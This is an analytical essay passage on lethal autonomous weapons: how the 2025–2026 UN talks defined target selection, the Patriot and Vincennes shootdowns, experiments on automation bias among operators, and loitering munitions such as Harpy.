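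Armed forces rarely choose a target in a single decision. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how NATO staffs narrow down candidates in stages. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts look for individual candidates, study them and check how reliable the intelligence is. Staffs then review whether each candidate is a lawful target, and commanders rank those that pass. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the object it is about to attack is the approved target. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staffs apply the same criteria faster and less formally.

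Autonomous weapons in service perform only the end of this sequence. The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar loitering munition, searches an area its users have chosen and attacks any emitter that matches its library of hostile signals. People have already decided that such radars are worthwhile and lawful targets. Sari thinks a weapon that performs the whole sequence is unrealistic for now, because it would need computing power and intelligence comparable to those of a headquarters and would have to judge the reliability of its sources.

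He concludes that selection is never fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon. This is true of the process as a whole. But if a missile sent to attack a class of ship hits the lone destroyer in the strait, the missile has selected that ship without any person making a decision about it in particular.

### Why one verb mattered

A definition that joins "identify", "select" and "engage" with "and" covers only weapons that do all three. A government can therefore exclude its weapon from the definition by showing that people perform just one of these steps, and "identify" is the easiest to contest.

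If identifying means making the target profile, people always do it. Engineers and operators set the speed limits for Phalanx, and analysts assemble the Harpy's library. The definition would then exclude most existing weapons and many future ones. If identifying means matching a sensed object to a profile, the definition covers Phalanx, which does this with every radar contact, and even an old Harpoon, which does it crudely when it discards a weak echo.

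Sari counts at least five meanings of "identify" in the records of the talks: detecting an object, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, building the profile in advance, and classifying the object in law as a military objective. Phalanx detects and matches but does none of the others. At the March 2026 session, some delegations welcomed "identify" because it tied the text more closely to the legal principle of distinction. Others warned that the clause might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, a concern that makes sense only if the word means detecting or matching. Delegations could support or oppose the same verb while thinking of different weapons.

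Positions also changed over the years. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, treated identifying a target as part of selecting it. In 2018 Britain argued that a gun like Phalanx detects targets within parameters its controller has set but does not select them by its own reasoning. By that standard almost no weapon selects targets. Even a drone with a trained neural network matches images to a type of target that somebody chose for it, which hardly counts as reasoning.

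The scope of a definition also depends on whether its terms are joined by "or" or "and". In 2019 the group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. Read literally, this wording covers any missile that steers itself, even one whose crew fired it at a single ship they were watching. If the wording used "and", it would cover that missile only if someone could show that it also identifies and selects targets.

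### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. Sari traces how the wording changed from version to version.

| Draft | What the weapon does without a human | Effect of choices people make in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | No provision |
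| 12 May 2025 | Select and engage | No provision |
| 5 September 2025 | Identify, select and engage | Setting the target or its profile does not take the weapon out |
| 18 December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | Setting the parameters of targets does not take the weapon out |
| 5 March 2026 | Identify, select and engage | The same, but the weapon is out if a person chooses the specific target |
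| 5 June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | The same, but the weapon is out if people determine the specific target or group of targets |

In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify", reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Others objected that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could bring in weapons the group had never meant to discuss.

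Negotiators at the September session tried to satisfy both camps. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists three papers by the chair on this passage in three days. At the ICRC's suggestion, a draft restored "identify" and defined it as scanning the surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object to a profile made in advance. This definition followed the broader reading. But the draft also included weapons whose operators had chosen the specific target, so it could have covered a Harpoon fired at one known destroyer.

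By December the draft no longer defined "select", though it still used the verb. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the condition that no part has consensus until the whole text does. A sentence added in March 2026 excluded weapons whose specific target a person has chosen, reversing the September draft on that point.

The broader reading of "identify" largely prevailed even without a definition. Once a text provides that a weapon still counts as autonomous when people set the characteristics of its targets, a government can no longer argue that its weapon does not identify targets because engineers wrote the profile. It could still claim that matching an echo to a profile is not identification in the legal sense. Sari wanted the group to return to "select and engage" partly to prevent such arguments, but the chair was still using all three verbs on the last day.

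### Paragraph 25

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group adopted it by consensus at its 4 September session, which ran into the early hours of 5 September according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text that was not yet public.

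Hours before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. The United Nations transcript of this statement is machine-made and unofficial, and a few sentences are garbled, but it gives the structure of paragraph 25 and some of its key phrases. The opening describes a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it "is capable of". Sub-paragraph (a) still covers a weapon when people have set only the potential targets or their characteristics, but excludes weapons when people have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Sub-paragraph (b) concerns the weapon's effects. Sub-paragraph (c), as Türkiye described it in the same session, leaves the characterization open to future understandings.

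The chair stated that neither a weapon's design purpose nor its primary function decides whether it falls under the paragraph. The group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms. Earlier in the week, Israel had preferred wording about components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage" a target, while Norway, Canada and others wanted to keep the word "can". The choice between purpose and capability would affect a gun that its makers meant for manual fire but fitted with an automatic mode. A gun that can fire by itself falls under the paragraph, though components built to recommend a target might not. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on intended use.

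Delegates spent much of 31 August debating whether to keep the chair's wording, "specific group of targets", or change it to "group of specific targets", as the ICRC had suggested. Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh favoured the change. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of that day's debate, Bangladesh feared that the chair's wording could let a weapon pick individual targets within a broader category. South Korea replied that delegates could keep it if they all understood it the same way.

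The chair's statement defines a specific group as one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, "for example, a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people name only a category or class and the weapon determines which objects to attack, the exclusion does not apply. This definition addresses most of Bangladesh's concern, but people still do not have to single out each ship in the formation.

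Norway had proposed a narrower reading three days before the chair's statement. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, its delegate gave two examples of what the exclusion covers: one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, and a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not qualify, even if the operator had identified each of them, because they are neither one target nor one group in the same place. This is surprising, because an operator who has identified three people individually has decided more than an operator who has pointed at a convoy. The chair's wording does not mention location, so three separately chosen targets may well count as a group that people have determined, but he gave no example that would settle the question.

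Ireland argued that the exclusion creates a loophole, because what an operator knows about a target gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil had suggested that people should also have to determine when and in what circumstances the weapon attacks, and the chair displayed a version referring to "the moment of engagement". Israel objected that the question is who determines the target, not precisely when the weapon carries out the decision. Japan doubted that anyone could fix the moment precisely. Britain proposed the "circumstances" of engagement and the United States the "timing of attack". Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, only anticipate them.

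China's delegate said that weapons triggered by their victims have existed since the First World War, and that their users cannot know when the attack will happen. Requiring users to know this would therefore bring many non-autonomous weapons under the characterization.

When a captain fires a missile at a destroyer 400 km away, the missile flies for 27 minutes. The captain chooses the ship, and he determines the moment of the attack fairly well because he knows when he fires and how fast the missile flies. But he cannot determine the circumstances, because almost ten other vessels may be within the area the destroyer could reach. The missile is outside the characterization under the Israeli view and might be outside it under the American wording, but it could be inside it under the British wording. The chair's statement on the last day mentions no condition about time or circumstances, and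 if the final text has none, Ireland's loophole remains.

Phalanx shoots at missiles and rarely kills anyone, so governments could have argued that it is not a *lethal* autonomous weapon. A draft quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* defined "lethal" as able to cause death to a person, and added that using a weapon only against objects did not exclude it. The group later deleted the definition but kept the point about objects in sub-paragraph (b). In the final week, Israel and Greece wanted to add "with lethal force" to the opening. Belgium feared that this would exclude weapons that cause harm without killing, so it preferred to drop the addition but could accept "with force" as a compromise. The choice makes little difference to Phalanx, because its capability is what counts, and its fire killed the navigator of USS Iwo Jima in 1989.

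The understandings are weaker than the text. When the chair invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and it said it would not address paragraph 25. It then called the characterization descriptive and denied that the group's work should lead to a binding instrument. No delegation contradicted the chair, which helps anyone who relies on his reading. But silence late on the last day of a three-year negotiation is weak evidence of agreement, and a later conference could read the paragraph differently.

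### Who verifies a target that nobody has seen

Whether a weapon selects its own target also affects how the law of precautions applies. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If the weapon chooses a particular target an hour after launch, it is unclear when they can verify it.

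Sari's summary of his study, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), divides the duty into four tasks. Attackers must gather information about a prospective target, assess how reliable that information is, classify the target in law, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they classified. Sari calls this last task individuation. A commander can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but this doesn't show whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

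A crew that chooses one ship can complete all four tasks before it fires. If people choose only a class of target, the weapon must pick out the individual target itself after it has found something. With the Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the library of radar signals and set how close a match must be. The munition then collects signals, assesses the match and picks one emitter. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

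The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, does more of the selecting. Its recognition software learns the features of a type of target before the strike, then searches the camera image for them. These features are only proxies for the ones that matter in law. For instance, the shape of a truck may suggest that it is military but cannot show who is using it that day.

The ICRC, by contrast, holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Before they activate an autonomous weapon, they must satisfy themselves that every strike it could make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation. To make this realistic, the ICRC proposes strict limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and situation of use.

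Sari objects that matching a sensed object to a profile is already part of verification, so people cannot keep that duty for themselves and leave the machine only technical work. He also argues that at activation there is no particular target to verify. The ICRC insists that attackers keep gathering information during an attack, which in an autonomous weapon only the machine can do. He concludes that no autonomous weapon could be lawful if every legal determination had to precede activation. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, since it wants to ban only unpredictable weapons and those that target people.

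His argument is strongest on land, where launchers and vans use the same roads. It is weaker where the surroundings already rule out most harmless objects. At sea, a crew that has checked for friendly aircraft can be fairly sure in advance that anything Phalanx fires at will be a legitimate target. The crew of the Japanese destroyer Yugiri could not be sure in 1996, because it knew an American aircraft was towing the target. How much people can verify in advance depends on how many harmless objects could fit the profile in the chosen area and time, and the ICRC's limits are meant to reduce that number.

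Sari's premise also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Even if only the weapon can confirm its target, the attackers might have been able to use another weapon that lets a person look first, and the duty to do "everything feasible" could oblige them to use it. Sari answers that Article 57 does not reserve these tasks for people, as long as people remain answerable for the result.

He offers three ways to deal with obligations that arise after activation. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which takes time. It can make the legal assessment itself, although weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current machines. Or it can break off its attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be at risk. An anti-ship missile, for example, would abandon its attack if a ferry was close to the destroyer. This last option is the simplest to build,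 but it would make the missile useless in a busy strait.

Sari relied on another safeguard in the June draft, which required the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In his view, the functions had to meet this threshold before any verification task could be left to a machine. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer mentions these qualities. A government that follows Sari's reasoning will therefore need another source for the threshold, such as its own tests and legal reviews.

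### Six cases

Nobody at the talks ruled on individual weapons. In the table below, the chair's understandings settle the formation and class cases. The answers marked "inferred" come from applying paragraph 25 to facts he did not address, and a government could reasonably contest them.

| Case | What people determine | Paragraph 25 | American category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on automatic | The mode, the speed limits and the ship's position | Inside (inferred) | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
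| Missile fired at a lone frigate | The ship | Outside for this attack (inferred) | Semi-autonomous |
| Missile fired at an identified formation, with the seeker choosing the ship | The group | Outside | Semi-autonomous |
| Missile sent to an area to attack any ship of a class | The class and the area | Inside | Autonomous |
| Anti-radar loitering munition sent to search an area | The types of radar and the area | Inside (inferred) | Autonomous |
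| Drone whose operator marks a vehicle before the link drops | The vehicle | Outside while it follows that vehicle (inferred) | Semi-autonomous |

Phalanx falls within the definition in paragraph 25 because its crew sets the characteristics of a target and the gun determines which object has them. The operator's ability to override the gun does not change this, since the test is whether the weapon is capable of attacking without intervention. American policy has a separate category for supervised weapons, but paragraph 25 does not. On the chair's reading, the gun remains a lethal autonomous weapon even when a sailor has switched it to manual, because it is still capable of firing by itself. The exclusion might cover a single shot that the sailor approves. Under American policy, the gun in manual mode operates as a semi-autonomous weapon.

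The case of the lone frigate shows a tension in the paragraph. The chair insisted that a weapon's capabilities are what matter, but the exclusion depends on what people have done before a particular attack. If capability alone decided the question, a missile that can also hunt for any ship of a class would not be excluded even when its crew has chosen one frigate. The exclusion would then cover only missiles too simple to do anything else, which is hard to reconcile with wording about the people "carrying out the attack". The more natural reading is that the missile is excluded for this attack but not for the next one if the next crew names only a class. The result is the same under American policy.

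The directive and the chair's characterization also classify an attack on a formation the same way. The directive gives a flotilla as an example of a specific target group, and the chair's example is a formation. But neither mentions the ships nearby. If a ferry passes between the warships, the crew has still determined its targets, and the seeker may still attack the ferry. The practice Harpoon that hit the freighter Jagvivek would also have been outside the characterization, because its crew had chosen a target, even though the missile hit a different ship. Paragraph 25 classifies attacks by what people decided, which does not reliably predict what an old radar seeker will hit.

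Sari treats an anti-radar munition as selecting its target when its users know which radars they want to hit but not where they are. He does not say the same of an anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar, because that missile only improves its aim at a target somebody has already chosen. A Harpy launched at a known site would probably not count as selecting its target either, so the same munition can be classified differently depending on whether its users have already found the radar.

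The drone is the hardest of the six to classify. Its operator has marked one vehicle, which matches Norway's example of the licence plate, and for the next few seconds the software only has to keep that vehicle in view. Suppose the vehicle drives under trees and two of the same model come out. The operator can no longer help, and the drone may attack either one. He still intends it to attack the vehicle he marked, and the American definition, which depends on what an operator has selected, would probably leave the drone semi-autonomous. Under paragraph 25, the drone has at least arguably determined the target itself, by choosing between the two vehicles. A designer could avoid the question by making the drone break off whenever it loses sight of the vehicle, but it would then miss many targets that drive under trees.

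The American and Norwegian classifications differ most clearly when an operator marks three vehicles in different places and sends an armed drone to attack them in turn. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers "individual targets" in the plural, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous. On Norway's reading, it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, even though a person chose every target, because the vehicles are neither a single target nor a group in one place.

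## What a supervising human can do in practice

Several of these classifications depend on whether a person approves an attack or can stop it, but they do not show whether he is in a position to judge it. If the operator runs out of time, a weapon that needs his approval for each shot does not fire and the attacker may get through, while a weapon he can only veto fires.

An operator needs four things to do either job well. He needs time to examine the contact and act, which a Phalanx crew with a few seconds hardly has. He needs information that does not come from the machine he is checking. He must understand how that machine goes wrong, so that he knows when to doubt it. And his orders, his training and the likely consequences for him must leave him free to hold fire.

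An operator needs independent information to catch most of a system's mistakes, and this need is easy to overlook. Suppose a radar system wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in a hundred as hostile, and an operator must approve every shot. An operator who compares each label with a separate list of flights might catch nine in ten of these mistakes, which leaves one friendly aircraft in a thousand wrongly labelled. An operator who only looks at the same radar track again will catch hardly any, so the rate stays close to one in a hundred.

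### The Tornado

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile, has been in service since 1984 and can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise an engagement before it fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. The fullest official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

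The Tornado was returning from Iraq at night and had just begun descending towards its base from about 18,000 feet. The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on the radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The crew sent a friend-or-foe query and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

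The Patriot crew had a minute, much longer than a Phalanx crew gets, but almost no independent information to check. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. The Tornado's transponder, which should have replied, had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. The crew took the missing reply as confirmation of the computer's symbol, but the computer had already used it in choosing that symbol.

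The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered that query either. The crew could have learned more from other people, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the surrounding air traffic, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

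The crew was poorly prepared to doubt the symbol. The computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The board would have preferred much tighter criteria based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew had completed its training, which focused on generic threats rather than false alarms.

The crew also had little practical freedom to refuse to fire, because the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they believed the symbol on their display, they expected a missile to hit their own radar. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

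American and British officials differed in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news report, reports US Central Command's finding that the failed transponder led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew followed existing procedures. The British defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Register (2004) quoted a harsher description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The British findings fit Caplin's statement best, because a faulty transponder explains why the Tornado did not identify itself, but not why the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile or why nobody at the battery could ask who was flying there.

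### The F/A-18

The second shootdown followed on 2 April, after commanders had tried to make Patriot safer. The engineering psychologist John Hawley describes these efforts in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army later asked his laboratory to study both incidents.

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units switched their launchers to standby but left the system in automatic mode. It could then track and classify targets by itself but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The change was meant to give commanders a second look before each engagement.

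Then radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries from battalion headquarters, wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

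There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted position, searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register, and he died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. First the radar system and then the missile had selected a target, and each time the people involved believed they were dealing with something else.

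The safeguard failed because the director misunderstood what his order would do. More time might have helped, but only if he had used it to ask about the mode. Independent information could have exposed the false track, though Hawley does not say what other sensors covered the area. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight, while it was still possible. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He is persuasive about the training, but the board's view also has some force, because somebody has to be responsible for using a veto that lasts until impact.

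Hawley counts the two shootdowns among Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. He blames both on a mismatch between the weapon and its surroundings. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few harmless objects could be confused with a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it, crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The Army came home with great confidence in the system.

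Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 working paper, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. His account therefore serves partly to vindicate him, and it is the only detailed account of the F/A-18 incident used here. However, the British findings on the Tornado support its central claim that crews had learned to trust the system too much.

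### What the armed forces changed

The quickest remedy was to take the decision to fire away from the batteries. After the second incident, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the final say to someone with a wider view of the air traffic. But a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission, so in Hawley's view the rule removed Patriot from combat. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. The Air Force still had this authority in 2017.

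The Army also added oversight to the chain of command and began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003. Instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications and show them how. Hawley considers the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong the most important change. But he also reports that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors recurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

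The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for a friend-or-foe check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would cover every way the transponder could fail. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations. They are modest, but they would help a pilot learn that his transponder had failed, so that he could follow the procedures for returning without one. The Tornado's crew had no reason to follow those procedures.

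### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser had the Aegis command system, but people made the decision to fire.

By the usual account, which follows the US Navy's own inquiry, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground there, and the crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching. They sent radio warnings and got no answer. In the final minutes, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, but the ship's recorded data showed it was climbing. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat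 and deciding to fire.

He had almost four times as long as the Patriot crew, and his ship had the aircraft's correct altitude. Neither helped, because the people around him had already decided what the aircraft was and read or reported the figures to match. The display made this easier because, by the same account, the operators had to read the altitude as a number on a small screen and compare successive readings themselves to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

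*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. It says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. This overstates what Aegis did. In the usual account, the system correctly recorded the climb and a civilian code, but did not identify the aircraft to the crew as an airliner. The crew seems to have misread the computer's output rather than distrusted it.

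The captain of USS Vincennes was free to hold fire, but he had reason to fear waiting too long, because Iraqi missiles had hit USS Stark in the same region little more than a year earlier. A rule that a human must decide would have changed nothing aboard Vincennes, where humans did decide. The crew needed to rely more on the recorded data and less on one another's reports. In 2003 the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, so a rule that the computer must decide would not have protected the aircraft, but an instruction to be more sceptical of the machine might have saved it.

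### Twenty-eight air defence systems

These incidents involved only two weapons, and both became famous because they went wrong. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked for a wider pattern in a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used. Eleven are short-range systems such as Phalanx, eleven defend a larger area, as Patriot does, and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, Bode and Watts described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could find figures, they recorded its response time and how many targets it can follow at once. They also studied in detail four systems involved in shooting down civilian or friendly military aircraft.

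Some researchers conclude that the operator's role has shrunk from active control to passive supervision. As machines took over detecting, tracking and ranking targets, people kept a few very hard tasks. Someone who has been watching a screen for hours has to notice that the system is wrong, work out why, and step in before it fires. For several short-range systems, including the Russian Pantsir-S1, the reported time from detection to engagement in automatic mode is around six seconds. The much longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

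This is good evidence of what designers have built, but weaker evidence of how crews behave. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and they warn that their entries are indicative rather than definite. Governments rarely publish the rules under which crews may use automatic mode. A response time of six seconds is the machine's minimum, and an operator who expects an attack may have been following the target for much longer. Because Bode and Watts deliberately included systems involved in disasters, their catalogue cannot show how often supervision fails.

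Hawley's experience supports their conclusion about the role. In 2004, a general asked his laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer was largely that nobody can. People are poor at watching a machine that almost always works, and the less they do themselves, the longer they take to understand a problem. He considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

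Bode and Watts name three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choices instead of over-trusting it. They must also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts do not list time separately, although most of the evidence in the catalogue concerns it. It should be a separate condition, because the Tornado's loss shows that even a crew with a minute to spare may be unable to meet the others.

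### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did, or to fail to act because no alarm sounded. Accidents alone cannot show how common either error is, because nobody investigates the times an operator rightly overruled a machine and nothing happened.

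Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds of seven or ten seconds each. In most test rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, whether that adviser had finished its training, and whether the advice was right.

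Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 per cent of the time after advice from an AI, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. They interpret this as a learning curve on which a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. People who got all five practice pictures wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

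These figures measure reliance on the advice rather than error, because half the advice was correct by design and switching was often sensible. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right on average, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer. The effects are small, and the main statistical models explain 2 per cent or less of the variation in who switched.

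Kahn and her colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets and compared the 236 who took part with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
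|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. This is encouraging, but it does not show why the cadets were more careful. The researchers suggest military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to AI training as an explanation, since knowledge of AI did not predict who made the error. The two groups also took the test three years apart,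 and the cadets all came from one country.

The bottom row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as evidence of algorithm aversion, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. They describe the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them. That gives about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis, and random advice should have contradicted the first answer in only half of those. The row therefore seems to include many trials in which participants had no reason to change their answer because they already agreed with the AI. If so, very little can be learned from it about distrust.

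The experiment probably also understates how much crews rely on a machine they know well. Its AI was wrong half the time, while a weapon in service may be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The design also could not detect the second kind of error, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. And a cadet who misidentified a picture lost nothing, while the Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

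### Training, displays and earlier decisions

Defenders of supervised weapons can fairly reply that these failures had remedies. The cadets' results suggest that some groups resist bad advice better than others, and crews can learn specific skills, such as how to query a classification. But the training has to resemble the problem. Hawley wants operators to practise on hard cases until they know when to trust the system, and he criticises the rote drills that Patriot crews did before 2003. He also doubts that simulators can fully prepare anyone for the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene.

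Design can make a crew's task easier. A display that marks an aircraft as climbing spares the operator from comparing numbers during a battle. Patriot's launcher controls could have warned the tactical director that returning a launcher to ready would cause it to fire. Confidence labels are less reliable. The West Point cadets switched their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described an adviser as fully trained, against 4.6 per cent when they did not. The experimenters had assigned the labels at random, so the "fully trained" advisers were right no more often than the others, though Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust. Such a label helps an operator only if somebody has tested the system in conditions like the operator's.

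Machines can also prevent human mistakes. A computer that compared the height reports aboard Vincennes with its own data could have warned the captain that the two did not match. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on checking each target would let some through. He warns that people can trust a machine too little as well as too much. He objects to using the same mode when there are few missiles in the sky and many friendly aircraft.

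People can exercise much of their control over a weapon before they activate it. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the missing codes, the aircraft's planned route and the battery's poor communications. All eight were in place before the symbol appeared on the screen. The crew could not correct any of them in the one minute they had, but officers with days to prepare could have corrected several.

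Bode and Watts nevertheless think the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use is decisive, and they are right that preparation covers only the failures somebody has foreseen. Preparation also depends on the next person understanding it. After the first shootdown, officers exercised control in advance by putting Patriot's launchers on standby, but this precaution failed when a tactical director gave an order without realising that it would fire a missile.

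## Loitering munitions and drones that recognise targets

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area, sometimes for hours, until there is something to attack, then dives into it. Its crew sends it away, whereas the crews of Phalanx and Patriot stay with their weapons and can watch a display while they work. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains that the waiting gives the person doing the targeting time to decide when and what to strike. Most of these weapons work that way, but a few search for targets themselves, and nobody has to be watching when they find one.

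These weapons differ most in what the operator has specified before losing contact with them. An anti-radar munition such as Harpy carries a list of radar types and an area to search. A drone with target lock follows one object that its operator has marked on the video. A drone that searches with learned recognition has only an area and some types of object to look for, such as trucks or artillery, and picks the individual object itself.

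Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. For most of them, the makers advertised that an operator must authorise each strike and can call it off. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. That count is badly out of date after three more years of war in Ukraine.

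### Harpy and the search for radars

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes Harpy. Its seeker is a radio receiver that picks up the signals air-defence radars must transmit to detect aircraft. The munition homes on any signal that matches its stored library. It can wait for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC website. The long wait is useful because radar crews who fear an attack often switch off their radars, but they cannot keep them off all day without leaving the sky unguarded.

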